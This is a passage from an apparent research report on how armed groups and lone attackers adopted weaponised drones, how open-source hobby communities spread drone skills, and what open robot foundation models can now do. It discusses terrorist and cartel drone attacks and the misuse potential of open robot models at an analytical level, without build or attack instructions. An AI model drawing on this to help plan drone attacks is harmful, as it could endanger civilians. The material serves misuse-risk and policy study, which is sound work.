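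This account came from a single French outlet, Intelligence Online, and describes suspicions, not convictions. Later reports make similar claims. According to unomasuno's *Cárteles mexicanos entrenan drones con veteranos colombianos de la guerra en Ucrania*, the Washington Post reported in September 2026 that Mexican cartels were using money and coercion to recruit Colombians who had returned from fighting in Ukraine. If the reports are true, organisations with plenty of money and free access to online videos still thought it worth forging passports or threatening people to get experienced pilots.

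### Lone attackers and small cells

*Persistent Threat of Drone-Enabled Lone Actor Terrorism* (Dass, 2026) collects recent plots by individuals and small cells. It finds that interest in drones is growing but that most of the plots came to nothing.

The drone often had only a supporting role in these plots. In Michigan in 2025, a National Guard member allegedly used one to observe a military base where he planned a mass shooting. Police in Indonesia found a small drone among the belongings of people plotting to attack the Pope in 2024, and Dass thinks they probably meant it for surveillance. Mohamed Al Bared, an engineering doctoral student in Britain, built a prototype he intended to send to Islamic State fighters abroad. In two of the plots, the drone was to be the weapon. Belgian authorities uncovered a plot against the prime minister, Bart De Wever, in October 2025, and American authorities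 arrested Skylar Philippi as he prepared to attack a power station in Tennessee.

Lack of technical ability doesn't explain these failures well. Al Bared was an engineer, and one of the Belgian suspects was studying cybersecurity. Pro-Islamic State channels have also circulated drone manuals since April 2024, which Dass believes are lowering the barriers. But attackers still need explosives, and Dass notes that making them can take skill and experimentation. Someone without territory has to experiment near neighbours and police. Buying materials, asking for advice and looking for accomplices all risk discovery, and if a person working alone is arrested, there is no organisation to carry on.

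All this trouble also brings little reward. Consumer drones can't carry much, and someone who wants to kill people has simpler options, as the Michigan plan to use guns suggests. Even people who get a drone into the air may fail. The Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, survived an attempt to kill him with drones in 2018. Dass thinks the main effect of a successful drone attack by a lone actor might be panic, which could make the method attractive despite its limits.

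Arrests are a biased sample of attempts because the police may never hear about a plotter who gives up after a few weeks. The number of attempts is therefore unknown. Successful attacks with many deaths would be hard to miss, so their absence from Dass's account is better evidence of how far these groups have got than the number of arrests is.

### How long adoption took

In January 2013, DJI began selling its first Phantom, a quadcopter that was nearly ready to fly out of the box. This starting point is slightly arbitrary, because hobbyists could already buy kits and other models, but it allows a rough comparison.

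| Group | First recorded armed use | Time since January 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Islamic State | October 2016 (first deaths) | Almost 4 years |
| Mexican cartels | 2017 or 2021, depending on the source | 4 to 8 years |
| Colombian armed groups | 2019, but regular only from 2024 | 6 years, or 11 |
| JNIM | September 2023 | More than 10 years |
| FLA (its predecessor) | July 2024 | More than 11 years |
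| ISWAP | December 2024 | Almost 12 years |

The table gives two dates for Mexico. Ginn and Goodwin put the beginning at 2017, and ACLED's first record is from 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Deadly Drone War Terrorizing Colombia* (2026). The table leaves out Hamas and the Houthis because they began with purpose-built aircraft, and HTS because there is no reliable first date for it.

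These groups' delays range from four years to twelve, which is too wide a spread for availability to have set the pace. Each group's start depended on something else, such as the end of a ceasefire, the arrival of people with the right experience, or a neighbouring group's success.

FPV drones followed a different pattern. Hobby racing took off around 2015, but armed groups showed little interest for years, until the war in Ukraine demonstrated what the drones could do. HTS was using them by autumn 2024, ISWAP flew something similar that December, JNIM had them by February 2025 and the FLA by June, so four groups on two continents adopted them within about nine months.

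This looks like the burst the Combating Terrorism Center expected, or at least its beginning. The event counts are consistent with that, since ACLED has recorded about 670 armed-drone events in Latin America since 2018, and Amaya reports that more than 72 percent of them happened after the start of 2025. But much of the growth comes from more groups doing what the Islamic State did in 2017. The limit of what groups can do has moved mainly through faster aircraft, better pilots and larger coordinated launches, and JNIM, one of the busiest groups, has stopped advancing.

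### Sponsors and experienced people

Only the Houthis' long-range drones clearly required a state's help. Lyammouri and Milnes say the Sahelian groups have no state sponsor, and think these groups are now limited more by a shortage of drones than by a lack of ability. To produce drones by the hundred thousand, as Ukraine does, the groups would need the backing of an industry or a government.

Nearly every case involves experienced people. HTS reportedly had Ukrainian operators, and Hamas had Zouari. Dissident FARC factions in Colombia recruited former guerrillas who had handled explosives during the long civil war, according to UNMAS, and Mexican groups have sought out former Colombian soldiers. Ginn and Goodwin consulted drone pilots in Ukraine about criminal use and concluded that human expertise was still central to the capability, including that of engineers, workshop staff and people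 who can modify software as well as pilots.

Skill spreads within a group once it has a few such people. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that basic operators flew 71 percent of the documented attacks in the region they studied in 2024, but 43 percent in 2025. NCITE's *Webinar Recap* (2026) describes workshops and dedicated drone operators in the Jalisco cartel, and the FLA has publicly announced a drone unit. These are smaller versions of what the Islamic State built around its committee, and are much less well documented.

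### Evidence of autonomy and AI

There is no well-documented case of any of these groups letting AI steer an armed drone. The evidence is easy to misread because "autonomous" can mean several things. An ordinary consumer drone holds its position without help, and some long-range drones of the kind the Houthis have received follow a route programmed before take-off, but neither task requires the drone to recognise anything in a camera image. The AI assistance relevant to robot models is software that recognises something in the image and steers by it. Armies in Ukraine use such software, and by late 2024 there were reports of thousands of drones that flew the end of their route without a pilot.

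The word "swarm" causes much of the confusion. News reports used it for the FLA's attack at Gao, and so do Lyammouri and Milnes, but they explain that the attack does not meet the NATO or US Department of Homeland Security definitions, which require autonomous drones that communicate with one another. The FLA had 18 pilots for its 25 drones, so its drones were closer to a group of remote-controlled aircraft, like those the Islamic State had in Mosul.

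The most suggestive detail also comes from the FLA, whose own footage appears to show operators adjusting a "lock" on a moving target. "Lock" could refer to a tracking function in the camera or control software, like those hobby drones have long used to follow cyclists and skiers. But Lyammouri and Milnes present the adjustment as a sign of the operators' skill and do not identify any software.

UNMAS describes the drones used by armed groups in Colombia as mainly remotely operated and mentions autonomy only as a future concern. NCITE's researchers likewise list "AI-enabled autonomy" among technologies that will help the cartels. The most advanced control method reported from Mexico is a fibre-optic cable linking the drone to a pilot, who controls it for the whole flight.

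In October 2026, a website reprinted the ADF article on African drone attacks under Solano's name, with a list of key points labelled as AI-generated. The list includes the much stronger claim that terrorist groups are increasingly using AI-powered drones that fly without human operators. It gives no group, place or date, and the claim should not count as evidence until somebody supplies them. The reports of JNIM's AI use are more credible, but they concern only advice.

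AI steering could still have escaped notice. A viewer of a propaganda video usually cannot tell whether a pilot or a program guided the last few seconds of a flight. Investigators examined the components of Russia's Lancet attack drone and found an American-made AI computing module. No comparable finding is publicly known for the drones of JNIM, the FLA, ISWAP or the Latin American cartels, but few of their aircraft reach a laboratory that publishes its results.

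## How do hobbyist and maker communities spread the skills?

Nearly all the armed groups that made fast progress with drones had experienced people. Much of the early teaching took place on hobby websites. In May 2007 Chris Anderson, then editor of the technology magazine Wired, was building a small unmanned aircraft around a Lego robotics kit. He knew little about drones, so he started a website, DIY Drones, where people like him could ask each other questions.

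The discussions soon led to software. According to ArduPilot's own timeline, Anderson and another enthusiast, Jordi Muñoz, founded a company in 2009 and released the first ArduPilot board, a small circuit board that could fly a model aircraft. The code went online that November, and over the winter a third member, Jason Short, rewrote it from scratch. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Open Source Dronecode Project Aims to Build Dominant Drone Platform* reports that by the mid-2010s the website had more than 100,000 users and up to two million page views a month.

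Betaflight, the most popular control software for FPV drones, came out of a series of splits among volunteers. Its ancestor, MultiWii, used the motion sensor from a Nintendo game controller. Volunteers moved the program to faster chips, then fell out, and one of them copied the code to start a rival version, called a fork. QuadMeUp's *A brief history of a flight controller*, by the developer Paweł Spychalski, describes the split that followed. Racing pilots who wanted new features quickly got Betaflight in 2015, while people who wanted satellite navigation got a separate fork called INAV. The version both came from was abandoned by about 2018. The Linux Foundation's *Drone & Flight Controller Firmware* now counts 6,455 contributors to Betaflight and more than 28,000 across ten such projects.

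These quarrels show that maintainers have little power, because anyone who dislikes a decision can copy the code and keep developing it without them.

### What the communities publish

The hardest problem is keeping the aircraft stable, which requires the flight controller to read its sensors and correct the motors continuously. Most hobbyists don't know enough mathematics and programming to write software that does this, but they can use ArduPilot or Betaflight instead.

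Parts lists save beginners the money they would spend replacing incompatible components. Tutorials put the steps in an order that works, and other members help with problems the tutorials don't cover. For example, a drone can flip over on take-off for several reasons, and someone who has seen it happen many times can often identify the cause from a photograph.

Some of this experience is now built into the software. Betaflight offers presets, saved settings that give a newcomer a good starting point within seconds. Adjusting a drone by feel used to take a lot of practice.

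Code is much less useful without proper testing and documentation. Righetti and Boulanin point out that even technical experts may struggle to reuse data and algorithms that lack them. Members of a busy forum do this work for free, for everyone who reads it.

### When the software went to war

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked several Russian air bases with small drones that ran ArduPilot. Anderson responded, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy", according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. In a second post, reproduced in ITC.ua's *The drones that destroyed the Russian planes were controlled by ArduPilot software*, he credited Muñoz and Short as co-creators. Short wrote that the drones had taken out half of Russia's strategic bombers, while 404 Media put the share at a third. Both early figures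 were probably too high.

The software was free to anyone, but the operation took 18 months to plan, according to OpenUK's *Open source drone warfare and vibe coding on the battlefield* (2025). The operation also needed an intelligence service that could work inside Russia. The attack is therefore good evidence that hobby software can do military work, but not that a small group could repeat it.

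The founders' amazement seems inconsistent with the project's rules. ArduPilot's code of conduct, dated January 2018, commits its developers not to knowingly support or facilitate weaponisation (ArduPilot, 2018). The project can reject contributions or ban people who break the rule, but it cannot sanction someone who downloads the code and never contacts anybody. In *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a discussion on the project's forum, a member of the development team wrote that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. Another participant said he was selective about whom he helped.

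ArduPilot's maintainers refuse to help with military uses. When someone asked in *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW?* whether anybody was testing the software in Ukraine, the reply was that the project takes no part in any war and won't discuss military matters. The project's written guidelines for AI coding assistants also prohibit them from generating code that supports weaponisation.

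Righetti and Boulanin note that Ukrainian makers of attack drones widely use Betaflight. The project's maintainers have said much less about this, and its about page covers racing, filming and long-range flying but not the war.

Open Robotics, which maintains the widely used Robot Operating System, took the same position as ArduPilot. In a statement that Robohub published, it said that its licences make it difficult or impossible to limit military use, but that it would not contribute expertise or labour.

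One closed-source developer had more power and used it to shut down BLHeli_32, the standard software for the component that drives a hobby drone's motors. Hackaday's *The End Of BLHeli_32* reports that the Norwegian owner cited illegal use by sanctioned countries such as Russia. In *Blheli32 is no more, servers are down, flashing is disabled*, ArduPilot users were already turning to an open alternative called AM32, and one promised to make sure it worked "in the coming days". Another said that businesses depending on BLHeli_32 were in real trouble. Armies were using BLHeli_32, but a substitute was available almost at once, and the clearest losers were civilians. It is not known whether the shutdown delayed any Russian unit.

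### Why files alone often fail

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic description of tacit knowledge in the 1960s: "we can know more than we can tell." Most people who ride a bicycle can't explain how they stay upright, and someone who has read a good explanation will still fall off. Tacit knowledge includes physical skills like this and judgement, such as knowing which of ten possible faults to check first.

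Personal contact matters even to experts. In the early 1970s, the British sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser. The physicists could read the design in scientific journals, but Collins found no laboratory that had succeeded from the written account alone. Those that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

Building a drone from standard parts is mostly a matter of following instructions. Flying an FPV drone well takes more tacit skill, like riding a bicycle, because FPV drones do far less to steady themselves than ordinary camera drones.

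### Ukraine's kitchens and drone schools

After the full-scale Russian invasion in 2022, Ukrainians built drones in kitchens, bedrooms and garages. In *Civil Society as Arms Producer*, Zarembo and Csernatoni (2025) describe one volunteer team that could assemble 15 a day and another, led by a 15-year-old, that made 30 a month. They conclude that basic assembly takes little technical knowledge, since the volunteers use imported parts and follow a ready-made plan. An instructor interviewed for *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) called the work "basically advanced Lego" and said he knew grandmothers who had made hundreds of drones.

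Volunteers also added in-person teaching to online courses. More than 9,000 people registered for a free online course in drone engineering in late 2023, and just over 1,200, or about 13 percent, finished it. Some who dropped out may have learned all they wanted. One of the organisations behind the course also started a hands-on one. OPB's *Ukraine's DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a Kyiv workshop where a volunteer was training a woman whose relevant experience was in cross-stitch. Within a couple of weeks she was soldering components, with an experienced person checking her work.

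Training pilots took much longer. According to GZERO Media, the biggest obstacle to using more FPV drones was that they are very hard to fly, so schools opened across the country. The defence ministry had approved more than 30 by November 2024. One instructor told Matlack and colleagues that six weeks covered only the basics. A serving pilot said that a good FPV pilot needed several months at a school and then six weeks to three months in combat.

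Zarembo and Csernatoni, by contrast, say that small drones need little operator training. That is hard to reconcile with the pilots' accounts. The evidence for training has its own bias, because four of the 12 people Matlack and colleagues spoke to taught at or ran drone schools and so had reason to think schools important. But the army kept many people in training for months, which it probably wouldn't have done if they could have learned the skills from a manual in a weekend.

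The skill then spread inside the army. The same pilot said that his company had one drone pilot in the winter of 2023, and that by autumn 2024 there were 300 across five battalions. The hobby also contributed a way to practise. Euronews (2026) reported in May on military training competitions modelled on civilian drone racing.

### Myanmar's resistance

The groups that took up arms after Myanmar's military coup in February 2021 are a better test than Ukraine of what a non-state actor can learn from public material. Ukraine had a government, foreign money and, by its digital minister's count, 300,000 IT professionals, all of which these groups lacked.

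Myanmar's resistance groups learned to use drones quickly. ACLED's *The War From the Sky* dates their first reported drone use to December 2021, ten months after the coup, and counts more than 2,100 drone strikes by them from then until mid-2025. The groups began with shop-bought drones and later assembled their own from commercial parts. LSE IDEAS's *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (2026) ranks the conflict second to Ukraine's in drone use.

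In an article on the website of the American radio station WDEZ, a former long-distance bus driver who leads one of the resistance units said his unit had learned to build larger drones from experts' videos on social media. Three other resistance members described similar methods. This is the strongest evidence in the drone record that published material can teach a great deal to people with no technical background.

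The videos weren't enough on their own. Units also learned through testing and practice, and some then taught others. The bus driver's unit spent four or five months testing what it had built. A group in Karenni State told The Diplomat (*Myanmar's Drone Wars*, 2022) that its members had become proficient by practising on models from a toy shop, and that it was now training other groups in person and online. ACLED describes another organisation, Shar Htoo Waw, as a hub of knowledge for drone units elsewhere.

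The recruits also brought skills. NDTV's *In Myanmar's Civil Strife, The Drone War Has Started Fighting Itself*, an opinion article, lists students, programmers and engineers among those who fled the cities, alongside farmers and delivery riders. Geopolitical Monitor's *An Inside View into Drone Warfare in Myanmar* describes a jungle compound in Karenni State where they could work, with separate workstations for electronics, programming and repairs, each with a bomb shelter underneath. By then the resistance had taken about 80 percent of the state.

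By July 2025, Myanmar's army was catching up with the resistance in drone warfare and perhaps moving ahead, while jamming and supply problems were crippling the resistance's fleets, according to DW's *Myanmar's armed rebel groups lose edge in drone warfare* (2025). Better tutorials would not have solved the jamming or the supply problems.

### Which route mattered most?

A group can learn from published material, from strangers who answer its questions, or from experienced people who join it or work for pay. Experienced people seem to have made the most difference to how fast a group advanced. The best evidence is that ISWAP, a jihadist group around Lake Chad, carried out its first documented armed drone attack three years after the resistance in Myanmar did, although public material was equally available to both in 2021. The groups differed in many other ways, including how much they wanted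 drones, but an influx of educated young people into the Myanmar resistance is a plausible part of the explanation. Mexican cartels' reported efforts to recruit veterans of the war in Ukraine also suggest that experienced people matter.

Almost every group had access to the published material, so it can't explain why some did better than others, but they might all have done worse without it. A unit led by a bus driver could not have written its own flight software, though Ukraine presumably could have. Probably, then, open code and videos mainly affected how many groups could start, while experienced people mainly affected how good they became.

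The evidence is thinnest for help from strangers. Nikkei's *In Pictures* names online forums as one of the keys to the Myanmar resistance's drone effort, but it is hard to tell whether its members read old answers or got new ones. Private conversations also leave little trace for researchers. Myanmar's resistance was fighting a junta that many outsiders despise, whereas a group that people regard as terrorists would have to hide its purpose or find sympathisers. ArduPilot's refusal to help probably has some effect, but only on people who say what they want the help for.

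### Cronin's argument

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin argues that weapons technology has historically spread in two ways. Governments develop some technologies in secret, as they did with nuclear weapons, and can control who gets them for a long time. Other technologies are open, meaning that ordinary people can buy, alter and combine them. Her main historical example of an open technology is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867. Miners and builders bought it in huge quantities, and by the 1880s revolutionaries in several countries were using it in attacks.

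Violent groups, she argues, usually want a device that is cheap, simple, portable and easy to get rather than the most advanced one, and they often find uses for it that its inventors never considered. Shops and hobbyists are therefore a better guide than military laboratories to what such groups will use next.

Consumer drones fit this description well, and CTC Sentinel (2025), the Combating Terrorism Center's journal, similarly says that cheap drones "democratize air power". But Matlack and colleagues argue that Ukraine's results came from the people around the drones, including soldiers, volunteers, investors and schools, who together improved the drones far faster than any non-state setting could. If they are right, access to an open technology doesn't give a group the people it needs to make that technology effective.

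FPV drones add to the objection. They went from hobbyists to armies and only then to non-state groups, so Cronin's two patterns ran together.

Cronin could reply that armed groups don't need to reproduce Ukraine's system, because they can wait and copy whatever worked. She expects them to be late adopters, and mostly they have been. Her argument is a good account of where the equipment comes from, but it is less useful for predicting when a group will start or how good it will get, because both depend so much on people.

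### From drone forums to LeRobot

Hugging Face's LeRobot resembles the early DIY Drones, but with better funding and a free online robotics course. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), which announces a July release, shows that the barriers for beginners are still falling. The release includes a model that is ready to run on the project's low-cost arms and a browser interface that replaces typed commands. A guide for newcomers explains which computer they need and how long training will take, questions that people used to ask on forums.

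The datasets that LeRobot's users share have no real equivalent in the drone communities. To make one, a person steers a robot arm through a task while the software records the camera images and movements, so nobody has to put the skill into words. With the July release, the person can also watch a trained model work, take over when it goes wrong and save the correction for the next round of training. The recordings capture the performance itself, not just a little of an expert's judgement as Betaflight's presets did. The need for tacit knowledge may therefore be less of a barrier to misusing robot models than it was to misusing drones.

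How much a recording helps depends on how well the recorded skill transfers to a different machine or task. A recording of someone picking up a red cube also leaves out why the camera was placed where it was and what to try when the arm keeps missing. Whoever sets up the robot still has to know these things, or know someone who does.

People with practical experience of robot foundation models are harder for an armed group to find than drone pilots. Ukraine's main state drone programme had trained more than 10,000 operators by 2023, and armies on both sides of the war have trained many more since. No war has yet produced a comparable number of people with experience of robot foundation models, and most who have it work in universities and companies. This difference could shrink quickly if armies start to use these models widely.

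A robot-learning community could adopt rules like ArduPilot's and refuse to help with weapons. It would lose almost nothing, but it should expect little benefit, because help from strangers has the least evidence behind it of the ways these skills might spread. Closing the datasets and code would do the field far more harm. Righetti and Boulanin, who are among the people most worried about misuse, write in an essay for IEEE Spectrum that losing open platforms would be devastating to robotics.

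A student with a cheap robot arm can now try experiments that used to require a laboratory, and a researcher can check another team's result on the same data. Sharing also improves safety. ArduPilot's rewrite in the winter of 2009 already included a response to a lost radio signal and an automatic return home, and every hobbyist who downloaded it got both. LeRobot's July release added a test with about 10,000 variations in lighting, camera position and wording, which developers can use to learn when a model is likely to fail before they run it near people.

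## What can open robot models do today, and how much skill do they demand?

The recordings that people share through LeRobot are used to train robot models. How much skill a user still needs depends on what a model can learn from such recordings and how well it performs in situations they don't contain.

### How a vision-language-action model works

A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts as a vision-language model, a network that has learned to connect pictures with words from an enormous collection of internet images and text. Before anyone attaches it to a robot, it can find the mug in a photograph of a kitchen and tell whether it is to the left of the sink. Sa, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* that these networks recognise objects but cannot predict contact forces or how a soft material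 will deform.

The developer then teaches the network to move by imitation. A person steers a robot through a task, often hundreds of times, as the designer of a set of robot challenges explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. During training, the network receives the camera images and the instruction from one moment of a recording and proposes a movement of its own. The training program measures the gap between this and the person's movement, then adjusts the network to make the gap smaller. In the simplest version, the quantity to reduce is the average of

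(proposed movement − demonstrated movement)²

over all the recorded moments. The challenge designer had expected some tasks, such as putting a key in a lock or spreading peanut butter, to require sensors that measure force. Physical Intelligence managed them with cameras and more demonstrations.

The action head is the part of the network that produces movements. It normally outputs a short sequence of movements, called a chunk, instead of one movement at a time. For a robot with two seven-jointed arms and a gripper on each, every step takes 16 numbers, so a chunk of 50 steps takes 800. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and requests the next chunk. Working in chunks lets a large, slow network keep a robot moving smoothly.

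Many recent models produce their chunks by flow matching, which starts from random numbers and shifts them towards a movement that a demonstrator might have made. Suppose the demonstrator turned a joint by 10 degrees and the random starting value is 50. The developer gives the network the halfway value, 30, and trains it to output −40, the change from the starting value to the correct movement. After many such examples, the network can turn new random numbers into a plausible movement. The method also works for tasks that people do in more than one way. If half the demonstrators reached round the left of a vase and half round the right, flow matching can produce either movement, whereas a network that learned the average would hit the vase.

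A well-known weakness of imitation is that small errors can build up. If the gripper ends up a centimetre too far to the left, the next camera image looks slightly different from anything in the recordings, so the next movement is likely to be a little worse, and the robot drifts further from what it has learned. Chunks help because the network makes fewer decisions that could start the drift. Some developers also let the model practise and reward it for success, which can teach it to recover from mistakes that no demonstrator made.

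To use the model on a different robot, the owner fine-tunes it on demonstrations recorded with that robot, because the new robot's joints and camera position may differ. The model has already learned to recognize objects such as mugs, so it needs far fewer recordings than one trained from scratch.

### What developers have released

NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, released GR00T N1.7 in April 2026 for humanoid robots. It has 3 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns during training. One part interprets the scene and breaks the task into steps, and another turns the result into motor commands. NVIDIA (2026) trained it on data that included 20,854 hours of video from cameras people wore while they worked, and found that going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of such video more than doubled average task completion. In total, NVIDIA counts about 32,000 hours of real recordings, equal to 16 years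 of full-time work for one person, and 8,000 hours of simulation.

The release includes the model's weights and the code for running and fine-tuning it. In circulating copies of NVIDIA's documents, the repository notes list the licence as Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, but the model card lists NVIDIA's own Open Model License. NVIDIA presents the model as cleared for commercial use either way. It has also published a robotics dataset with more than 350,000 real and simulated recordings of robot movements.

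Of Physical Intelligence's downloadable models, π0 and π0.5 each have 3.3 billion parameters, and a variant called π0-FAST has 3 billion.

Chinese companies have released at least as much. In June 2026 the robotics newsletter topicqueue remarked that closed releases were starting to look like the exception, after three Chinese models with open weights appeared at about the same time:

- Alibaba's Qwen-VLA learned from robot recordings, video filmed from a person's viewpoint, simulation and navigation data. It handles both manipulation and navigation.
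- Wall-OSS-0.5, from the company X Square, has 4 billion parameters and learned from more than a million recordings on over 20 types of robot. X Square reports that it can do some tasks without any fine-tuning.
- AGIBOT's τ0-WM has 5 billion parameters. Its 27,300 hours of training data include 17,800 hours in which people steered two-armed robots.

The phone and appliance maker Xiaomi followed on 5 August with Xiaomi-Robotics-1, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026).

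τ0-WM belongs to a newer family, world action models, which predict how the scene in front of the camera will change as well as how the robot should move. They can learn a great deal from ordinary video, which is much easier to collect than robot demonstrations. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 comes in versions with 16 and 64 billion parameters, under a licence called OpenMDW 1.1. The German image-generation company Black Forest Labs released the weights and code of a 7-billion-parameter model in September. In November the American video company Runway released Praxis-1, which has 27 billion parameters. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) lists the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning it, all under Apache 2.0.

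Several of these models have taken the same test, RoboLab-120, in which a simulated robot gets instructions such as "place the white mug upside down on the yellow tray". The scores come from Runway and from Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026):

| Open model | Type | Parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis-1 | World action model | 27 billion | 46.2% |
| FLUX 3 Action | World action model | 7 billion | 42.9% |
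| Cosmos 3 Nano | World action model | 16 billion | 36.8% |
| π0.5 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 28.0% |
| π0-FAST | VLA | 3 billion | 15.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | VLA | 3 billion | 7.2% |
| π0 | VLA | 3.3 billion | 5.0% |

The best open model therefore fails more than half the time on simple tabletop tasks, though the best score has risen quickly from one generation to the next. The table also helps explain how π0 could fold laundry in its developer's demonstrations and still score 5 percent. A model trained extensively on one job with one robot can do that job well but still do poorly on jobs that weren't in its training.

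Some other published scores are much higher, such as Qwen-VLA's 97.9 percent success rate on LIBERO, an older simulated test. But LIBERO comes with human demonstrations, and developers commonly fine-tune their models on these before testing. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model can learn a known task from good examples, which may be all that someone with one job to automate needs.

### Results on real machines

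Simulation leaves out many problems that real robots face, such as worn gears and slippery packaging. Developers of open models often publish little about how their models handle these problems. In its announcement of GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA names three real robots on which it validated the model but gives no success rates. Runway says that partners run Praxis-1 on a humanoid, an industrial arm and a warehouse robot, but it doesn't give success rates either.

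More numbers are available for closed systems. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduces Google DeepMind's most capable VLA so far, which only the company's robotics partners can use. Google tested it on more than 200 real tasks. Its success rate at closing a toolbox lid was 93 percent, up from 0 for an earlier model, and its success rate at moving a hanging mug to a table was 75 percent, up from 29. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports that success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0 to 52 percent (*谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%*, 2026).

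On working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot running the model moved metal brackets from bins to containers in the right order, with 96 percent success. A second Google model tracked the overall job. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that Google did not disclose the number of trials or how long the task took, so it is hard to know how reliable the 96 percent figure is. One failure in 25 attempts would also be a lot for a car factory.

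General-purpose language models are now the strongest competitors to robot models. They control a robot by writing code based on its camera images. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-model evaluation company Playground, ranks two closed language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, above every model designed specifically for robots. This is a recent change. Some time before these two models came out, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed at driving a robot's joints directly and did better at supervising a ready-made controller.

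Tests on real robot arms show fast progress from a low base. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, has each model attempt 16 tasks on two-armed robots, 30 times each. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 41.2 percent of attempts, up from 19.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It was the first model in this test to tie a knot in a rope or spread out a T-shirt. Other models had failed all 143 valid attempts at the T-shirt task.

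Averages like these hide big differences between tasks. When GPT-6 Astra controlled an arm in September, it put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The block can land anywhere in the bowl, but the puzzle piece has to go in exactly the right place, and a camera helps little once the arm obstructs its view.

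Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) found the same unevenness in simulation. The company gave language models control of a virtual humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands, and set them ten household and light industrial tasks. Each model had five practice rounds per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of its 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2.

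Thirty of those 61 successes came from three tasks that GPT-6.2 Astra completed on every attempt: playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The models did better on tasks that need precise positioning and some thought than on tasks with floppy or awkward objects.

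Language models are also slow and expensive to run. On a set of especially hard real-robot tasks, the best one finished one in ten, and Playground estimates that each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115. If the pace of improvement since September continued for another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten, taking around 3 minutes and costing about $12 for each. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. Most of the recent jump came from two models released eight days apart, so the faster projection is based on very little data.

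A small open model can react much faster than a general-purpose model, and developers have started to combine the two. Black Forest Labs used a general-purpose model for planning and its own model for movement, and got up to 54 percent more successes per dollar. The planner in such a system does some of the work of the step-planning component that Physical Intelligence left out of its π0.5 release.

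### A model that flies

Most open models control robot arms, but the same design works for a drone if the action head outputs waypoints, the next few positions to fly through, instead of joint angles. The best-documented recent example is *OpenFlyV2* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026), presented in October. It has 1 billion parameters and runs on a small computer aboard a commercial DJI drone, so it needs no connection to a server. It can produce a set of 12 waypoints ten times a second. The drone's ordinary flight controller follows them and keeps the aircraft stable.

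The researchers built a collection of about 70,000 simulated flights and 60,000 questions and answers about aerial views, and trained the model on part of it. They then tested the model in 100 real flights in China, at a park and three other sites such as university campuses. An operator typed an instruction for each flight, involving one landmark in half of the flights and two in the other half, and nobody intervened after that.

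OpenFlyV2 succeeded in 48 of the 100 flights. A flight counted as a success if the drone stopped near the right landmark within the time limit or, when there were two landmarks, reached both in the stated order within that limit. A person judged this by eye. With only 100 flights, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38 to 58 percent. The researchers describe the result as zero-shot because the model had not trained on any real flights, but it had trained in digital reconstructions of two of the four sites.

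Liu and colleagues do not break down the 52 failures by cause, site or type of instruction. Some may have occurred after the drone reached the right place. In simulations of a version without the final stage of training, the drone entered the area around its goal in 68 percent of runs but ended the flight properly there in only 57 percent. The researchers also list noticing and recovering from wrong turns as unsolved problems.

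In simulated places it had not trained on, OpenFlyV2 succeeded in 53 percent of runs, compared with 37 percent for the best competing model. None of the competitors could run on the small onboard computer. The main advance is that a model this small can do the job, although not reliably. The code has been promised but is not yet public, so these results show what is possible more than what people can download today.

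Short manoeuvres are easier. In *UAV-Flow++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to follow brief instructions, such as hovering beside a landmark. It succeeded in 93 percent of 273 simulated tests, up from 76 percent before it practised in simulation with rewards for success. The model also learned from 30,692 real flights by certified pilots, each with more than 800 hours of experience. It runs on a ground computer and sends commands by radio. This project needed a large team of expert pilots to supply its data, whereas the other project needed detailed virtual worlds and 200 people to check the written instructions and answers, 40 percent of which they rejected.

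### Why long chores fail

A success rate that sounds good for one step can be poor for a whole chore. Suppose that a household robot has to put a mug in the dishwasher. It must find the mug, grip it, open the dishwasher, place the mug in the rack and close the door. If each step works 90 percent of the time and the steps don't affect one another, the chance that all five work is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

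or about 59 percent. To finish the chore nine times out of ten, the robot would need almost 98 percent on every step.

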